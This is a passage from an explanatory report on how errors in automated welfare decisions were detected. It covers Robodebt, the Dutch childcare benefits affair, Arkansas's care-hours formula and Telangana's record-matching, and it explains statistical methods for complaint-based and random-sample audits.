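Published counts of the rulings differ slightly. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* records the minister Bill Shorten, a political opponent of the government that had run the scheme, telling parliament that the Royal Commission found 424 rulings against averaging. The Canberra Times gives 431, along with 114 that accepted averaging in the circumstances. The Royal Commission issued a corrected report four days after the first version, which may explain the difference. On either count, the department lost about 79% of these cases.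 The 114 rulings that accepted averaging are weak support for the scheme because, according to the Royal Commission, they did not consider the legal provisions that might have made averaging unlawful. Shorten also said that in more than 500 cases the government's lawyers never argued that any law allowed averaging.

Several hundred defeats is a lot of evidence for one legal point, but a small number for a scheme of this size. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) puts the total at 794,000 debts against 526,000 people, with one in 2,000 debts reaching an outside review. (The 431 and 114 rulings together give a slightly higher rate, about one in 1,460.) Counting the rulings took the government a great deal of work. Nobody had labelled Robodebt cases as such, so staff had to read through debt files looking for suspiciously even earnings. They could not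 do the same for the department's internal reviews, and nobody knows how many people gave up after losing one.

The argument became public in July 2017, when Peter Hanks, a senior barrister, criticised the scheme's legal basis at a conference. While he was speaking, a government lawyer in the audience emailed summaries to the chief counsel of Human Services, who sent one to the head of the department that evening. In April 2018 Carney, whom the government had not reappointed to the tribunal, published his reasoning in a law journal. Middle-ranking officials at Social Services read it and pressed for outside advice. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent them draft advice concluding that the law did not permit this kind of averaging. The department paid the bill but never asked for a final version, and the draft did not reach the minister or the head of the department.

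Two claimants went to the Federal Court in 2019, and in both cases the government tried to avoid a ruling that would apply to everyone. The first case prompted officials to ask the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, for his opinion, but they took five months to send him the papers. He replied on 24 September 2019 that aspects of averaging were unlawful. The government announced on 19 November that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging, and the court made an order in the second case on 27 November.

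The detection delay, counted from the start of the scheme in July 2015, was about four years and four months. Two and a half years passed between Carney's first ruling and the Solicitor-General's advice, and a better complaints hotline would not have shortened that period. The halt came eight weeks after the advice.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked afterwards whether parents had been entitled to it. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and if they could not prove they had paid their full share, the authority could reclaim the entire year's benefit. For example, if childcare cost €10,000, the benefit covered €8,000, and a parent could document only €1,800 of her €2,000 share, she would owe the full €8,000 because of the €200 gap.

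A machine-learning risk-classification model scored applications and sent those with high scores to staff for checking. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The model made some parents more likely to face a check, and the rule determined how much a parent lost if the check found a gap. Making the model fair would have spread the checks more evenly but left the €8,000 demand as it was. Foreign parents would still have faced more scrutiny if only the rule had been changed, though a proportionate rule would have reduced the demand.

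The authority also kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe) shows how the list and the models reinforced each other. Once someone was on the list, a risk model flagged any new signal about them and passed it to a caseworker. More checks gave caseworkers more chances to find something wrong, or to think they had. Until 2019 the authority also used data from the list to train and test the models, so past suspicion shaped future scores. People stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average.

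Staff used a tick-box to mark certain parents' cases "1x1" by default, to show that somebody still needed to assess them. Officials at the national debt collection centre thought the mark meant proven fraud and refused those parents a personal payment plan. A parent who owed €8,000 was therefore in much more trouble if their case had the mark.

Many of the families at the centre of the affair came under suspicion without the model's involvement. In 2014 the tax authority stopped the benefits of a large group of parents because they used the same childminding agency, which it suspected of fraud. The parents objected and went to court. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, wrote a memo concluding that it had wronged these parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and parliament did not see the memo until 2020. In August 2017 the National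 Ombudsman published a report on 232 of the families and called their treatment disproportionately harsh. He saw a problem with one investigation, but tens of thousands of parents nationwide turned out to be affected.

From 2018, journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL worked on the story, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept demanding documents. A junior finance minister resigned in December 2019. A parliamentary inquiry reported a year later that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the whole government resigned in January 2021.

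The Dutch courts failed in a different way from Australia's tribunal, where claimants usually won but their victories stayed private. Dutch parents often lost, because the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. An official who doubted the rule could therefore still defend it by citing the court. Counting successful appeals would have revealed the Australian problem early but made the Dutch rule look sound.

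### Compensation and accountability

Australia refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, according to Clarke and colleagues. They count 433,000 people with debts, fewer than Carney's 526,000. The government paid compensation after a first class action, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million.

Holding individuals responsible took longer. The Royal Commission referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in July 2023, but the NACC decided in April 2024 to take no action. It had to reconsider after its inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest. The NACC investigated in 2025 and published its conclusions in 2026. It found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell of Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officials while the 2015 cabinet proposal was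 being prepared, and Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison and the former head of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell, of corrupt conduct. Neither Withnell nor Wilson will be prosecuted over the findings, because key admissions to the investigators are inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence is too weak.

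In December 2020 the Dutch government introduced a flat payment of €30,000 for each wronged parent, with more for those who could show larger losses. By 2025 it had recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims, and many were still waiting for a full settlement. Political accountability came much sooner than in Australia, though the government's resignation in January 2021 did the governing parties little harm, since an election was due two months later. Palmen, whose memo her superiors had set aside, became the junior minister in charge of compensation in December 2024.

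### Did nobody know, or did nobody want to know?

One explanation for these delays is that the information never reached anyone who could act on it. There is good evidence for this in Australia, where the official in charge of benefit appeals admitted that she had never read Carney's key ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The Royal Commission, quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024), found that neither department had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions or raising important ones with senior staff. The Clayton Utz draft went no higher than middle managers. The Solicitor-General's opinion took five weeks to reach the responsible minister and six to reach Social Services. Enbergs and colleagues describe several divisions in the Netherlands entering risk signals in one database by different standards.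 Caseworkers could not tell who had registered or changed a signal, so they could do harm without knowing it.

The other explanation is that the right people knew and had reasons not to act. The scheme was supposed to save about A$1 billion, and stopping it meant admitting that the government had taken money unlawfully. The most direct evidence is that officials understood the 2014 advice well enough to keep it from the Ombudsman. The Royal Commission also found that Campbell had stopped a request for legal advice in January 2017 because she was concerned it might expose the scheme to the Ombudsman. Her case is more contested because she was later found not to have acted corruptly, but the finding against Wilson supports the same explanation. The closest equivalent in the Netherlands is Palmen's memo, which her superiors had before the Dutch Ombudsman reported.

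The strongest evidence for the second explanation is which complaints worked. In early 2017 the same minister and officials heard, often in the same letters, that the website was confusing and that averaging was wrong. They fixed the website but kept averaging. If the information had been getting lost, both complaints should have gone missing about equally often. The complaints differed in how much it would cost the government to agree. A clearer website would cost little, while giving up averaging would cost most of the expected savings.

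But the two explanations are hard to distinguish, because officials who expect their superiors to dislike bad news stop passing it up. The Royal Commission thought this had happened with the Solicitor-General's opinion. It suspected a culture that discouraged people from reporting problems, though it did not accuse the head of the department of bad faith over the delay. A minister in such a department may truthfully say that nobody told him. So the lack of a system for reading tribunal rulings may also have resulted from not wanting to know. The evidence for that is circumstantial, and neglect could have left much the same evidence.

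If the main problem is lost information, the remedies are cheap. An operator can label every complaint and appeal with the system that produced the decision, have one team read every appeal decision it loses, and send a summary to senior management. Australia has been slow to do even this. In 2024 the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined four agencies and found that only two had an agency-wide approach to learning from the tribunal's decisions. Services Australia, formerly Human Services, was not one of the two.

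If officials have reasons not to act on warnings, a better complaints channel gives them more complaints to ignore. The warning then has to reach someone who does not share those reasons and can compel an answer. Several recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) are of this kind: a legal duty on officials to help the Ombudsman, stronger powers for the Ombudsman to obtain information, and publication of first-level tribunal decisions that raise important points of law. The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accepts all 56 recommendations, at least in principle, although the Commission lists 57. The government refused one proposal, to end the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents, and that secrecy had helped to hide how Robodebt worked.

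A new tribunal opened in October 2024. Its leaders can refer a systemic problem to ministers, department heads or a review council, and the department concerned has three months to report what it has done. Its first referral concerned another method of assigning earnings to fortnights, on which the old tribunal had ruled against Social Services in August 2024. Unlike Carney's rulings, that ruling was public and came from a senior panel. Social Services paused recovery of the affected debts, but in October it announced that it would review them according to its own interpretation of the law. The review council declined to open an inquiry the following March. Carney considers the new powers a real advance, but points out that a department can meet the three-month deadline without fixing anything. The tribunal can also refer only the problems that somebody brings to it, so it did not catch the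 unlawful payment cancellations under the Targeted Compliance Framework.

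## What do legal-aid offices and community groups catch?

Advisers often spot errors that claimants miss, because they know the rules and see many people affected by the same system. *Computer says 'no!'* (Howes and Jones, 2019) describes a man with terminal cancer who moved in with his partner, after which the couple made a new claim for Universal Credit. Their statement showed a standard allowance, and they assumed that this was all they were due. After several months on too little money, they went to a benefits adviser, who saw that the award lacked an addition for people too ill to work, worth £328 a month. The statement listed only the additions that DWP was paying, so the couple could not have found the error by checking its figures.

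Offices can also detect faults by comparing cases across many clients. Suppose a fault affects one claimant in 50. An office that handles 40 of these claims a year will see it about once a year and may blame a clerk's error. If 30 such offices pool their cases, they will find about 24 similar ones. That may not be enough to rule out chance, but it is enough to ask the operator for an explanation.

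The operator may refuse to explain its formula to a claimant. In the United States, a lawsuit can force it to do so through discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath. Unless a judge excuses it, the operator must then explain the formula to the claimant's lawyer or admit that it can't.

### How Arkansas turned answers into hours

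ARChoices is an Arkansas programme within Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. It pays carers to help elderly and disabled people wash, dress, eat and move about at home. For about 17 years, nurses from the state's Department of Human Services assessed people and decided how many hours of help each one needed. The people who later sued had been getting up to 56 hours a week, according to the Arkansas Supreme Court's decision in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017).

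In January 2016 the department replaced the nurse's decision with a formula called Resource Utilization Groups. A nurse still visited and asked 286 questions. Software used the answers to place the person in one of 23 groups, and the department had set a fixed number of hours for each group, from 6 to 81 a week. The nurse could not move anyone to another group, even if she could see that the hours were too few. The formula used fixed rules and no machine learning.

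There was a case for the change. Two nurses might award different hours to people with the same needs, and federal officials had approved the programme on the understanding that Arkansas would use an objective tool, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. But the department did little to tell people about it. Its public notice in August 2015 described the merger of two older programmes and a higher rate for personal care. The new way of setting hours appeared only in the accompanying rules, in a 242-page packet. In December the department wrote to everyone on the programme, saying they would "continue to receive the same services".

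Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help with every activity, had his care cut from 56 hours a week to 32 in February 2016. Louella Jones had hers cut from 40 to 19. She told the court that she had sat in soiled clothing and gone without food because she could not prepare a meal.

That year severely disabled people began calling Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represents people on low incomes. Its lawyer Kevin De Liban said they called "en masse", in a press report held by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. About 100 people came to the office in roughly a year, according to its 2017 fact sheet *ARChoices*. Most had been getting 40 hours or more and had lost between 20% and 60% of them. A caller who knew only about her own cut might have blamed her nurse, but the number of similar cuts made that explanation unlikely.

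### What the lawsuits brought out

*Legal Aid Files Lawsuit Against DHS* (Legal Aid of Arkansas, 2016) records that Legal Aid sued in federal court in May 2016 on behalf of Ledgerwood and a 90-year-old woman. Legal Aid won that November. In January 2017 it sued again, in state court, for seven people who had lost an average of 43% of their hours.

The cases produced facts that no caller could have supplied. A department review in May 2016 had found that the formula cut hours for 47% of people on the programme, about 4,000. The plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that it had raised hours for 43%. The department kept no regular statistics on the cuts and had lost the data it used to set the hours for each group. The official in charge of the programme and his senior staff testified that they could not explain the 16-page algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could.

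The software was also faulty. At the federal trial, the department's program and the founder of the Resource Utilization Groups system got different results for the same client. The Markup (2020) reports that the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced the hours of hundreds of people. Even when a nurse recorded cerebral palsy correctly, the software could put the person in a group with too few hours. Each person received an 18-page report of their assessment, but rereading it would not have helped, because the fault was in how the software processed the answers.

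In February 2017 state judge Wendell Griffen stopped the department from reassessing the seven plaintiffs. On 14 May 2018 he banned the formula for everyone on the programme, about 8,000 people according to the Associated Press (2018), but only on the narrower ground that the department had not given the public adequate notice. The department could use the formula again once it had adopted the rule properly. The suit still achieved more than the Australian tribunal rulings that each cancelled one Robodebt debt, because it challenged the rule itself.

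The department proposed an emergency rule, and legislators approved it later the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). A contempt order against the department was overturned on appeal. The state's chief justice dissented, writing that the department appeared to have got round the ban "by running to the legislature", according to the same newspaper's *Justices overturn contempt of court*. Meanwhile, a federal official had told Arkansas that it could not let nurses go back to using their discretion.

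The formula stayed in use through 2018, three years after it began. Its replacement also used algorithms, and classified 30% of people on the programme as ineligible for any care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by lawyers who fought both systems. The lawyers say they told the state more than 20 times that it was illegal to cut people's care before giving them a chance to appeal. In 2023 the department agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a suit by three disabled people, and to change its procedures, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

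### Britain's Early Warning System

Howes and Jones wrote their report for the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a British charity whose Early Warning System collects cases from across the country. The cases come from welfare rights advisers, who can submit them anonymously, from enquiries to CPAG's own advice service, and from members of the public. According to CPAG's *About the Early Warning System*, staff analyse the cases for recurring problems. They then use short, anonymous case studies in legal work, in evidence to Parliament and in meetings with the DWP. The system received over 1,100 cases about Universal Credit between mid-2017 and May 2019.

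These cases helped CPAG find a conflict between the law and the software. Universal Credit includes an amount for children, but the software could not verify each child separately, so a family missing evidence for one child could lose the money for all of them. In a case from August 2022, a mother of four had recorded the wrong rate of disability benefit for one child, which made no difference to the amount of Universal Credit she was due. She is not a native English speaker and overlooked DWP's request for a correction. She lost around £1,500 a month for three months, until a welfare rights adviser got the case resolved.

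Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG) often can't tell whether the software or a member of staff made a mistake. Its *Digital universal credit system breaches principles of law*, which announced these findings in June 2023, called on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to publish Universal Credit's source code. DWP had promised to publish the code for two other benefits but not for this one.

In 2025 the Early Warning System again found awards that lacked the addition the man with cancer had missed out on. This time the claimants had moved to Universal Credit from an older sickness benefit, and CPAG raised the problem directly with DWP. In July, after many advisers had sent in cases like one a judge had already decided, CPAG showed DWP that it was not applying the judgment and asked it to issue guidance to staff. CPAG then questioned the accuracy of the guidance, and DWP issued a new version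 in October, according to Child Poverty Action Group's *EWS eBulletin* (2025).

Members of Parliament also see many people's cases, so they can notice patterns that a claimant alone could not. By February 2022, a DWP team that reviewed suspicious Universal Credit claims had suspended 174,000 of them and lifted only 5,346 of the suspensions, according to Child Poverty Action Group's *Risky business*. One MP, Kate Osamor, found that all 29 of her constituents whose payments the team had suspended were Bulgarian. That doesn't prove bias, since many Bulgarians may live in her constituency and the team may have been pursuing a real fraud.

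DWP later stopped suspending every claim that its AI fraud checks flagged. According to *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*, an official told a parliamentary committee that the change was a response to "feedback from claimants and elected representatives", though he also said DWP had cleared a backlog and could investigate faster.

### Merged records in Telangana

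In the Indian state of Telangana, low-income families can get a food security card, which lets them buy rice for about one rupee a kilo instead of 40. Families that own a car do not qualify. The state checks such conditions with Samagra Vedika, a system that combines up to 30 government databases into a profile of each resident. The Hyderabad police first used it in 2016 to profile people of interest, and the state began trying it on food cards the same year.

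Names and addresses vary between databases, so a system that accepted only exact matches would miss many car owners. Samagra Vedika uses machine learning to determine whether two records are similar enough to belong to the same person. If it links an applicant's family to a car, it tags them as ineligible. Officials may overrule the tag but must give reasons and evidence.

The system confused Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller in Hyderabad, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. Ali's wife, Bismillah Bee, had lost her card in 2016, and in 2021 officials rejected her renewal application because of the car. With help from ASEEM, a local charity, she found the car's registration number and its real owner. Officials agreed the algorithm had made an error, but then told her the family's income was too high, which was also untrue, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands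 of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation by Al Jazeera.

The journalists asked for the source code under India's information law, but the state refused because the company that built the system had "rights over" it. The journalists instead used bidding records and more than a dozen interviews with officials, activists and people who had lost their food subsidy. They also visited three of the roughly ten families in a court petition that began with SQ Masood, an activist at ASEEM, and confirmed that the system had wrongly tagged all three.

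Masood's petition led India's Supreme Court to order Telangana, on 27 April 2022, to verify in the field all the ration cards it had cancelled under a 2016 government directive. Press reports of the hearing put the number at over 1.9 million (The News Minute's *SC pulls Telangana over 19 lakh cancelled ration cards*) or 2.1 million (Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards*). The state received 491,899 applications for verification. By July it had processed 205,734 and approved 15,471 of them, or 7.5%.

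The investigation concludes that at least 7.5% of the cancellations were wrong, but the true share could be lower. Only about a quarter of those who lost a card applied for the check, and people with a good case were probably more likely to apply. The share could also be higher, because some eligible people may never have heard of the check and officials may have wrongly refused others, as they did Bee. The approvals don't show how many of the errors came from the algorithm. If the state approved the remaining applications at the same rate, the total approved would be about 37,000 households.

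Telangana had said that the system tagged a house or vehicle to the wrong person in fewer than 5% of cases. Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official responsible for it, argued that the old method of home visits had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. He also told South First (*Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*) that Al Jazeera had found only one wrongful exclusion, although by then the state had approved 15,471 applications from people whose cards it had cancelled. Telangana went on to use the same technology for new cards.

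David Nolan, a researcher at Amnesty International, pointed out that a system like this has to find enough fraud to justify its cost. That gives the state a reason to accept looser matches, which catch more car owners and also more people like Syed Ali.

### Who never reaches an adviser

About 2.5% of the people whose hours the formula cut came to Legal Aid of Arkansas. People whose hours went up had no reason to call, so the office could not have learned from its callers that the formula helped almost as many people as it hurt. Legal Aid also thought the most severely disabled people fared worst. That may be right, but people who had been getting the most hours had the most to lose, and so the most reason to ask for help.

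Reports also depend on where the advisers are and how much time they have. A district with no advice centre will send CPAG few cases, however badly the benefit system treats people there, just as some New York neighbourhoods are slow to report dangerous trees. Legal Aid of Arkansas took new cases by phone for 18 hours a week. De Liban now runs a non-profit that challenges such systems across the United States, but The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No* observes that one lawyer cannot keep up with a nationwide rollout.

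Some of the money for this work comes from government. Legal Aid and Disability Rights Arkansas, the two groups that opposed the Arkansas cuts, both had federal funding, according to Davis, in *Advocates in Arkansas at odds over Medicaid suit*. This was less awkward because they were opposing a state agency, though they disagreed over whether Disability Rights Arkansas could join the suit. In England and Wales, charitable foundations and the National Lottery Community Fund pay for the Early Warning System. In Scotland, it is paid for by a fund managed for the Scottish Government, which runs several benefits of its own. None of this shows that a funder has interfered, but a government can choose what kind of advice to pay for. In 2018 DWP funded the charity Citizens Advice to help people claim Universal Credit, but the funding did not cover welfare rights advice, according to Howes and Jones.

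Lawsuits are slow even when they succeed. Legal Aid of Arkansas went to court four months after the state began using the formula, and the statewide ban took another two years. In Idaho, a formula cut a disabled man's care in 2008, and a court found the formula unconstitutional in 2016, according to the AI Incident Database.

British groups may also have to begin with less information. In 2024 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, sent DWP a formal letter before a possible lawsuit over automated checks on Universal Credit claims. The charity had to piece together how the checks worked from public reports, parliamentary answers and information requests. Hall notes in a thesis that some British challenges to automated systems end before a judge considers them. The claimant may get what she wanted, but without a ruling that others can use. A suspended payment can be harder still to contest.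 One organisation told the Big Issue, a British magazine, that clients had waited for months without a decision that it could formally challenge.

An adviser may be the only person likely to notice some errors. Universal Credit usually pays private tenants under 35 only enough for a room in a shared home. Someone who has spent at least three months in homeless accommodation with certain kinds of support can get the higher rate for a one-bedroom flat, but CPAG found that the online form does not ask about this. DWP's record of such a tenant contains her age and rent but not her stay in homeless accommodation, so the lower payment looks correct. An analyst could search the whole database without finding the mistake, but an adviser can find it by asking her where she used to live.

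## How many reports or spot checks reveal a pattern?

When an advice network has collected 24 similar cases, it has to judge whether the system is at fault or the cases arose by chance. The total is hard to interpret because it depends on how many people the system serves and how readily they complain. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes looking at who sends the reports. If a group's share of the reports is much larger than its share of the people served, the system may be harming that group more than others.

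### From a share of reports to a relative risk

Take an invented benefit system in which one region has 10% of the cases and sends in 25% of the reports. Its over-representation, the share of reports divided by the share of cases, is 2.5. People there may suffer more errors, or they may complain more readily. The figure combines both effects:

over-representation = relative risk × relative reporting.

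Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate for everyone. Relative reporting is the number of reports per harmed person in the group, divided by the same number for everyone. The reports alone don't reveal relative reporting, so Dai and colleagues assume an upper limit for it, *b*. If the over-representation is at least *β*, then

relative risk ≥ *β* ÷ *b*.

In their example, every group reports at most 25% more readily than average, so *b* is 1.25. A group with at least 1.75 times its expected share of reports then suffers harm at no less than 1.4 times the average rate (1.75 ÷ 1.25). For the invented region, the same *b* gives a relative risk of at least 2 (2.5 ÷ 1.25). That average includes the region, so people there suffer errors at least 2.25 times as often as everyone else.

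The answer is only as reliable as the assumed limit on how much more readily people in the region report. If they might be 2.5 times as ready to report, the bound falls to 1 and the reports are no evidence of extra harm. A relative risk of 2 also does not show how common the harm is. The error rate could be 2% against an average of 1%, or 40% against an average of 20%.

Dai and colleagues show how to estimate the error rate itself, but this requires stronger assumptions. Suppose unharmed people in a group report as often as the average person, and harmed people report twice as often. If the group as a whole reports 1.5 times as often as average, the system must have harmed half its members.

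### Why repeated testing needs a stricter threshold

These calculations treat the 25% as exact, but early on it is based on very few reports. Even if the region had no extra errors and no extra readiness to complain, it would send five or more of the first 20 reports about 4% of the time. An operator that wants an early warning will look again after every new report, and each look adds to the risk of a false alarm. Someone who tosses a fair coin and applies an ordinary 5% test after every toss will eventually conclude that the coin is biased. The threshold therefore has to limit the probability of a false alarm across all the looks combined.

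One version of the test works like a bet. Imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that the next report will come from the region, at odds that are fair if the region sends 20% of reports, twice its share of cases. Each report from the region multiplies her money by 1.25, and any other report multiplies it by 0.9375. If the true share is 20%, she gains nothing on average, because

(0.2 × 1.25) + (0.8 × 0.9375) = 1.

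Her chance of reaching £20 is then at most one in 20, however long she plays. So if she does reach £20, the region's share is probably above 20%.

An operator that watches many groups needs stronger evidence before raising an alarm about any one of them, because each group could produce a false alarm. With 29 groups and a 10% limit on the chance of any false alarm, each gambler must reach £290. This takes about 770 reports if the region's true share of reports is 25%, and about 110 if it is 40%. Watching ten times as many groups would raise the 770 only to about 1,080, so an operator can reasonably compare many groups. The real test adjusts the stakes as reports arrive, because nobody knows the true share in advance.

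After those 770 reports, the operator has shown only that the share is above 20%, so it can defend a relative risk of 2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6. If the share is exactly 25%, no number of reports can prove that it is higher.

### Vaccine reports and mortgage refusals

Dai and colleagues tried their tests on reports to the US vaccine safety database about myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and fed in the reports in the order they arrived. They used three versions of the test and three thresholds, from twice to three times a group's expected share. Every combination flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports. The alarm would have come between 22 February and 20 April 2021. The fastest results came from a version whose protection against false alarms is only approximate. The two stricter versions took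 61 to 111 reports.

This was a favourable case because the difference between groups was large and the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis as a side effect. Doctors and vaccine manufacturers also have a duty to report to the database, while a wrongly refused claimant usually has to report the error herself.

Their second trial is closer to a benefit decision. They took 2019 records of American mortgage applications at three large lenders and simulated reports from refused applicants, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They wanted to detect refusals of people with healthy finances, but in one simulation every refused applicant complained, with or without good grounds. The betting test needed 519 reports on average to flag a group when the threshold was 1.2 times the group's expected share, and 9,977 when it was 1.8 times. The first groups flagged at these thresholds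 did have more refusals of people with healthy finances, at 1.65 and 1.89 times the average rate. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low threshold and raising it later, which their method allows without starting again.

### Harm that leaves the reports looking normal

The limit *b* guards against false alarms from groups that complain too readily, but it doesn't help detect harm to groups that rarely report it. Suppose the system harms a group at twice the average rate and the group reports half as readily. Its over-representation is 2 × 0.5 = 1, so a group with 10% of the cases sends 10% of the reports and looks normal. Reporting gaps of about this size exist among New York neighbourhoods and American fraud victims. So while an alarm is evidence of harm, the lack of one is poor evidence that the system is safe.

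The test also misses harm that falls evenly on every group. If a system wrongly refuses 30% of applicants in every group, each group's share of the reports matches its share of the cases. Defining groups by something other than personal characteristics partly solves this. Dai and colleagues suggest comparing batches of a medicine, and a benefits office could compare cases decided before and after a software update. That would reveal a fault introduced by the update, but not one present since launch.

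Patterns that affect small groups are also harder to detect by counting reports. Families in Northern Ireland faced about 3.5% of HMRC's Child Benefit enquiries and made up about 5.2% of the parents it wrongly flagged. Even if all those parents had been equally likely to report, the betting test would have needed nearly 5,000 reports to show that Northern Ireland had more than 1.2 times its expected share. The Belfast journalists who broke the story needed far fewer because families told them they had flown home through Dublin. Such details can help investigators identify the cause long before there are enough reports for a statistical test.

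### How many random checks are enough?

Random checks don't depend on anyone complaining. The operator picks cases by lottery and works out what each decision should have been. If a share *p* of decisions is wrong, the chance that *n* checks find at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1% of decisions are wrong, an operator who checks 299 at random has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99²⁹⁹) of finding at least one error. If all 299 are correct, the operator has good evidence that the error rate is below 1%.

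Finding one error is much easier than measuring how common errors are. To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, the operator needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*².

For a 5% error rate and a margin of one percentage point, this comes to 1,825.

| Aim | Random checks |
| --- | --- |
| See at least one error if 5% of decisions are wrong | 59 |
| See at least one error if 1% are wrong | 299 |
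| See at least one error if 0.1% are wrong | 2,995 |
| Estimate a 5% error rate to within one point | about 1,800 |
| Estimate a 5% error rate to within half a point | about 7,300 |

A sample of 1,825 is about as informative for five million cases as for 100,000, so a larger caseload hardly requires a larger sample. But a group with 1% of the cases would supply only about 18 of the 1,825, so an operator that wants to know how a small group fares has to sample that group separately.

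All these figures hold only if the reviewer recognises an error when she sees one. If she reads only the file, she will miss errors such as underpaying tenants whose stay in homeless accommodation was not recorded, so she has to contact claimants too.

### Checking only the suspicious cases

Many operators check only the cases that a risk score or a rule has marked as suspicious. Suppose an office receives 10,000 applications, approves 8,000 and refuses 2,000, 300 of them wrongly. A model flags 400 of the approved applications, and staff check them all and find that half led to mistaken payments. These checks can't find any of the 300 wrongful refusals, because the model flags only approved applications. A random sample of 20 refusals would have a 96% chance of including at least one wrongful refusal.

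The 50% success rate also can't be applied to the other 7,600 approved claims, because staff never checked them. If the office later retrains the model on the results of its checks, the training data will contain no information about wrongful refusals.

American states check refusals of unemployment insurance as well as payments. According to the Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, figures on the accuracy of payments go back to January 1988, and the checks on refusals began in August 2001. The ten smallest states each check 360 paid claims a year and the others 480, and the department kept these sample sizes for its 2025 round. Each state also checks 150 refusals of each of three kinds: "monetary" refusals, where the worker seems to have earned too little to qualify; "separation" refusals, where the reason the job ended rules her out;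 and refusals on other grounds, such as not looking for work. Investigators rebuild each decision using evidence from the claimant, the employer and others.

*Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a brief for a workers' rights group, reports that between 9% and 19% of refusals over ten years were improper. In 2023, 11.26% of monetary refusals were improper nationally, compared with 25.58% in California and 34.81% in Georgia. The state figures come from only 134 and 146 cases, so each has a margin of error of roughly seven or eight points. These samples are large enough to show that both states did worse than the country as a whole, but not that Georgia did worse than California. O'Rourke also warns against ranking the two states, because their rules differ.

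The checks also help to find causes. In Georgia, wrong wage records accounted for 98% of the errors in monetary refusals. In California, 97% of monetary refusals contained an error, but refusal was still the right decision in most cases. The state had usually failed to look properly at a worker's more recent earnings, but those earnings would not have qualified the worker anyway.

Repeated sampling can also reveal slow changes that no individual claimant would notice. The Department of Labor's *Building Resilience* (2025) reports that the share of separation refusals that were wrong rose from 7.6% in 2002 to 12.4% in 2022.

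Refusals are checked less thoroughly than payments. In the 2024 round, investigators did not interview the claimant in 41% to 56% of refusals, depending on the kind, compared with 19% of paid claims. They also examine only the stated reason for refusal. These limits may hide some errors, but the headline rates also include some refusals that the state had already corrected.

The USDA Food and Nutrition Service requires states to sample refusals and terminations of SNAP food aid every month. The agency reports that the national error rate rose from 23% in fiscal year 2016 to 44.5% in 2023, but the rate also counts faulty procedure, which may account for some of the rise. The spot checks on unemployment claims are more useful because they count improper refusals separately.

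### Telephoning the recipients

An operator can also ask a random sample of people whether they received what they were due. In *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (2021), Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues tested this in Telangana, the Indian state that used Samagra Vedika to check food security cards. In May 2018 the state began giving 5.7 million farmers cheques worth about $0.9 billion in total, at roughly $55 an acre. Local agricultural officers organised a meeting in each village to distribute them. No algorithm decided who got paid, so the experiment is evidence about monitoring officials, not AI systems.

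The researchers randomly chose 122 of the 498 officers. Before the distribution began, the state's commissioner of agriculture told them by video that a call centre would ring at least 100 of their farmers to ask whether and when they had received their cheques and whether anyone had demanded a bribe. The officers and their supervisors would then get a report rating their performance. The call centre completed 22,127 interviews, averaging four minutes, including some in the other officers' areas for comparison. The researchers measured the effect using bank records covering nearly all the farmers, so the result did not depend on who answered the phone.

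In the comparison areas, 83% of farmers eventually cashed their cheques. The announcement raised this by 1.3 percentage points, which cut the number of farmers who went unpaid by 7.8%. It also raised the share who cashed them before the monsoon, in time to buy seed and fertiliser, by 2.4 points, from 69%. The effect on eventual payment is less certain than the effect on timing, and could plausibly be from 0.1 to 2.6 points.

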